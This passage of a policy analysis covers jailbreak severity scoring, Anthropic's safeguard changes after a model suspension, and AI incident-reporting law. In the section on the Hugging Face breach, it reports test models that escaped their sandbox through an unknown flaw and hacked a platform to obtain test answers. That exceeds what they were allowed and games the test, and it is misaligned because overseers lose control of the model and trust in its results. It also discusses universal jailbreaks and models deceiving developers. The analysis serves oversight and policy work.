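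*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless version of a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free, widely used logging component that let attackers take control of other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The jailbreak technique would have scored 0 for breadth if it found only that flaw, and 0 for discoverability if a trusted finder kept the technique secret. The total might have looked modest for such a dangerous result, but graders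 could have raised the level because the draft specifically allows this for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works every time. In 2021, the same finding would have given attackers a new means of attack.

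The jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably also be rated CJS-0, because Anthropic says its tests showed that weaker models could give every answer in the report. An official who accepted the CJS scale and those test results would have had little reason to suspend Fable 5.

### Whether the scale favours developers

The scale would have cleared the company that proposed it, which is a reason to look at it carefully. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors rating their own flaws. It would prefer to put the work under an industry body such as OWASP, which is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. (The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies.)

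Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, because a jailbreak that gives criminals only what they can already get from another chatbot adds little to the danger. The idea isn't unique to developers, since CNAS's proposal for a government-run process makes a similar comparison. The difficulty is in who makes the comparison and how.

Capability gain matters more than any other axis because a score of zero on it ends the scoring. A developer that wanted a low score could choose comparison models generously, give them more help than the attacker had, or count one lucky success out of many attempts. The floor does not prevent this, since it applies only after someone has chosen the scores. Publishing the comparison models, the general form of the prompts and the number of attempts would let readers see these choices.

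The comparison also depends on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58 each. If graders count a jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Counting only what models do without a jailbreak sets a stricter baseline. Anthropic used this baseline in June when it wrote that other models needed no bypass.

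A finder's caution can also lower the score. Someone who tests a jailbreak only on old flaws, to avoid creating a real weapon, will tend to show no capability gain. A fair score would require running the technique on harder problems. An outside finder may lack the access or permission to do that, but developers and government testers such as CAISI could.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the four axes describe the jailbreak technique but not how the model is deployed. The same jailbreak would need a very different response in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber draws this lesson from two decades of scoring ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates how bad a flaw could be but ignores whether anyone is exploiting it and what the affected machine does, and the US government has stopped using it as the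 main basis for its repair deadlines.

### What became of Anthropic's promises

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to handle jailbreaks faster, cooperate more closely with the government, and reduce false positives. Of the three, false positives have the best published evidence.

It said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It gave no deadline for less severe cases. Monitoring a channel doesn't oblige anyone to reply, and the unanswered emails that a finder, almost certainly Kuszmar, complained about in December may have gone to an address the team doesn't monitor.

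Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks immediately and published the draft severity scale within days. Its September launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports that two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the new model's cyber safeguards. The post does not include the number of jailbreak reports received, their CJS levels or the times to fix, which would show how well the programme and the scale were working.

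In the same post, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The wording matches CJS-4, the top level of its severity scale, although the post doesn't mention the scale. If Anthropic means that level, this claim is weaker than its earlier one that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A confidential universal jailbreak that took months of work would score 0 for discoverability, and could be rated below critical unless graders chose to raise its rating.

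Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the scale, but that doesn't commit them to using it to grade jailbreaks of their own models. If one of them published a CJS level for such a jailbreak, that would be a better sign of adoption.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, let officials test the new safeguards it built in response, and give them earlier access to its most advanced models. Most of this would be hard for outsiders to check, because warnings about unfixed jailbreaks are normally confidential. The two sides worked together on one visible project, a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1.

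Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and then retrained it. This produced the 85% cut in diverted biology requests that Anthropic reported in August. If nearly every biology request was diverted before the change, and people kept asking the same kinds of questions, roughly one in seven would still have been diverted afterwards. The Fable 5.1 post instead describes the 85% as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Professional researchers would have noticed much less improvement, because both models still divert their work.

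The cybersecurity safeguards changed more fundamentally. Anthropic now lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. In June, what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do led the government to take it offline. By September, Anthropic permitted most of those uses in Fable 5.1. Competing models had improved since June, so letting people find flaws with Fable 5.1 added less to what attackers could do. The change also supports Moussouris's view that finding flaws is ordinary defensive work.

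Anthropic's headline claim is that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Further down, the post describes about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Interventions also include deliberate blocks, such as those Anthropic intended in July to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models would miss. Allowing such requests now would reduce interventions even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

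Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day data retention policy it had defended in June. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data, while Anthropic finished a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers. Under that system, the customer does any human review by default. This gives businesses more privacy, but Anthropic's staff will see less of what an attacker inside a customer's account is doing.

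On 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

The pause is consistent with Anthropic's objections in June, because withdrawing a model disrupts people who already depend on it, while holding back a new one disrupts far fewer. But the company was now delaying its own products because of weaknesses in its filters, which makes the officials' concern about those filters look more reasonable than it did in June, even if the jailbreak that alarmed them was minor. Improving the filters could mean stopping more jailbreaks or blocking fewer harmless requests, so outsiders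 can judge whether Anthropic has met its condition only if it publishes measures of both.

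## What the law requires developers to disclose

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to publish how often its safeguards fail, how many harmless requests they block, or how long it took to fix a reported jailbreak, so Anthropic can decide for itself whether to publish those figures. The laws mainly address large-scale disasters, and they require developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents to officials.

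The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the legislature then agreed to amendments that bring the RAISE Act close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text.

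The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
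| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must send to officials | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
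| May redact | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
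| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU gives models that were already on sale in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics. The most relevant to jailbreaks are how the company applies safeguards, reviews them before release, uses outsiders to test them and responds to serious incidents. The statute requires a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties, so a company that used none could arguably comply by saying so. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a stricter requirement, saying that frameworks must include independent assessments.

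The report on each new model must give people a way to contact the developer, though the law doesn't require the developer to answer their messages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

SB 53 makes some of a company's promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within seven days, missing that deadline could cost it up to $1 million. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

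A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A company can therefore withhold a classifier's exact threshold while telling readers that it has done so.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. The American fines apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but neither American law sets a fine for those that don't.

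New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules, so it might be able to ask developers for more information about safeguards without a new law.

### A biological jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose a researcher sends a large developer a universal jailbreak that gets its newest model to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer's staff confirm that it works, but nobody has used it to hurt anyone.

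In California, the developer would have to tell officials only if this were a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

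The researcher's jailbreak fits none of these categories. It has harmed nobody, and the last category applies only when a model tricks its developer. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

The jailbreak may well increase a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. The developer has to manage an increased risk under its framework, but doesn't have to report it as an incident.

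California also sets no deadline for a fix, and the developer does not have to publish anything until it releases a new or substantially modified model. The rule on misleading statements might stop the developer from continuing to advertise that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, since it could hardly defend that claim as reasonable and made in good faith. But the developer could comply by dropping the claim without mentioning the jailbreak.

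New York's law, which takes effect in January, uses the same four categories, so the same test will determine whether a jailbreak is reportable. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but doesn't apply to jailbreaks that aren't reportable.

EU law comes closest to requiring developers to report a jailbreak. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak alone would not qualify. But the Act imposes a continuing duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Code asks signatories for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. A signatory must update its model report, and send the update to the EU's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal biological jailbreak could easily provide such grounds.

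The developer might reply that account bans and monitoring still keep the risk acceptable, and decide that no update is necessary. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many days a developer has to fix the jailbreak, and the public might never hear of it. However, the European Commission can demand information and, if necessary, make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

A jailbreak used for a cyberattack would be even further from meeting the American definitions of catastrophic risk. They cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so they exclude an attack in which a criminal directs a jailbroken model step by step, however much damage it does. They also exclude the images that Grok made of real people.

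The American laws exclude information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A developer could not claim this exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic applied a looser standard in June, when it argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor and gave as its main evidence that other models could do the same.

### The Hugging Face breach and enforcement so far

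An incident in July 2026 tested what the reporting rules cover. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

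Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the breach. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to complete the task. It was even harder to show that the breach demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, so it would raise the same doubts.

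OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the breach five days after Hugging Face announced it. A compulsory report might have added little. New York's current reporting rule, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. California requires the same four things. A regulator couldn't tell from such a report how OpenAI detected the breach or how long it took to stop it.

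Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been hurt. A serious jailbreak would probably qualify. But filing a separate report for each of the 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 would waste everyone's time. For less urgent matters, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymise them. Officials would learn more from a quarterly count of jailbreaks by severity, with the time taken to fix them, than from hundreds of separate forms.

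As of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public, and New York can't enforce its law yet. The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months and doesn't appear to have used it. Governments did act over Fable 5 and Grok, but they used other powers, such as export controls and online safety law.

So far, most of the public filings are frameworks and system cards that companies publish themselves. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both California and New York. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with anonymised, combined information, and New York's regulator must do the same starting in January 2028. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported.

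Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. To file one, the researcher in the example would have to explain why the jailbreak qualifies as a critical safety incident.

The American rules may also change. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that separate state standards conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both states' regulators may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as their own.

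### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

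Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies agreed in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
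- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The four commitments don't mention jailbreaks or reports from outsiders, but they could cover both. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring controls "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and an internal team to see "that any issues are remediated". A company could reasonably count a biological jailbreak as one of these issues, or it could decide that the controls concern only what its models do in training and testing, and leave its reporting inbox unchanged.

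If the auditors do look at jailbreaks, they could check things that outsiders can't, by taking a sample of reports, comparing the dates when the company received each one, replied and fixed the problem, and trying the techniques again. But under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, so the public would learn the results only if the company chose to publish them.

SB 53 might indirectly give the accord some force. If a company falsely claimed in public that an auditor had approved its safeguards against biological misuse, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Failing to hire an auditor would not by itself break the rule against such statements.

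### Whether fear of liability keeps companies silent

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits keeps some companies silent, a suggestion that rests on negligence law. In an American negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. It helps to prove that the company could have foreseen the danger, and an email describing a jailbreak is evidence of that. An internal memo rating the jailbreak as severe is evidence that the company actually did foresee the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write down as little as possible.

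This explains a failure to investigate better than a failure to reply. The person who reported the jailbreak keeps a copy of the email, so the company can't remove the evidence of the warning by ignoring it. But the internal memo won't exist unless the company's staff study the jailbreak and write down what they find.

There is little evidence that companies behave this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main example is OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. The episode shows that OpenAI worried about being sued, but not that its staff ignored any report for that reason. Both companies also publish results of attacks on their own models and pay people to send them biological jailbreaks, which creates the records that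 the theory predicts they would avoid. Understaffed teams and large numbers of poor reports could explain much of the silence.

Secrecy can still help a company in court, because someone who can't find out which safeguards the company had will struggle to prove that they were inadequate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of transparency about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish who should be liable for harm.

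Compulsory record-keeping would reduce this advantage, because a careful company would no longer be the only one with damaging files. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or weaker risk assessments if they must report the findings and no rule sets how thorough an assessment must be. Exempting incident reports from public records requests only partly reassures companies, because a court may still order them to hand over the same documents.

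Liability can also encourage companies to fix reported jailbreaks. Suppose two companies receive the same jailbreak in March, and only one has blocked it by the end of April. In June, a criminal uses it on the other company's model to hurt people, because it no longer works on the first company's. The second company would find it hard to claim that the attack was unforeseeable. It could argue that the criminal was to blame, which the RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to do, but that argument is less convincing from a company that knew how the attack would work. US federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, so a company has less reason to delay a fix once somebody has been hurt.

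Overall, the law may encourage companies to fix jailbreaks quietly. Fixing a jailbreak lowers the chance of harm and therefore of a lawsuit, while announcing the fix mostly brings publicity and gives lawyers a statement to quote. That would fit the cases in which a flaw disappeared without the company saying anything, though companies have other reasons to keep quiet.

### Legal protection for testers

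A company could ban people who test its models in good faith or sue them for breach of contract, and some testers fear prosecution for hacking.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system don't exceed their access merely by using it for a purpose its owner forbids. That should help someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account, although courts have had little chance to apply the ruling to chatbots. Someone who opens a new account under a false name after a ban would have less protection.

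Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. It protects people looking for security flaws, but companies such as Google say a jailbreak isn't one.

In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. Officials refused, partly because they thought the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to ban accounts, which an exemption wouldn't have removed.

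SB 53 protects employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, but neither it nor the RAISE Act protects outside testers. These employees may report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to address it. Large developers must also let them report anonymously and send them monthly updates on the investigation, which is far more than most outsiders who report flaws get. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it may not help the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

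The EU's Code of Practice offers outside testers the most. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also agree not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing or publishing results, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not putting public safety at significant risk. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, but it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

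A biological jailbreak might well justify a longer delay, but the company would need a reason for it, and Anthropic's biology bounty doesn't require one. The Code's promise covers evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria, so it probably wouldn't protect a student who finds a jailbreak on an ordinary account.
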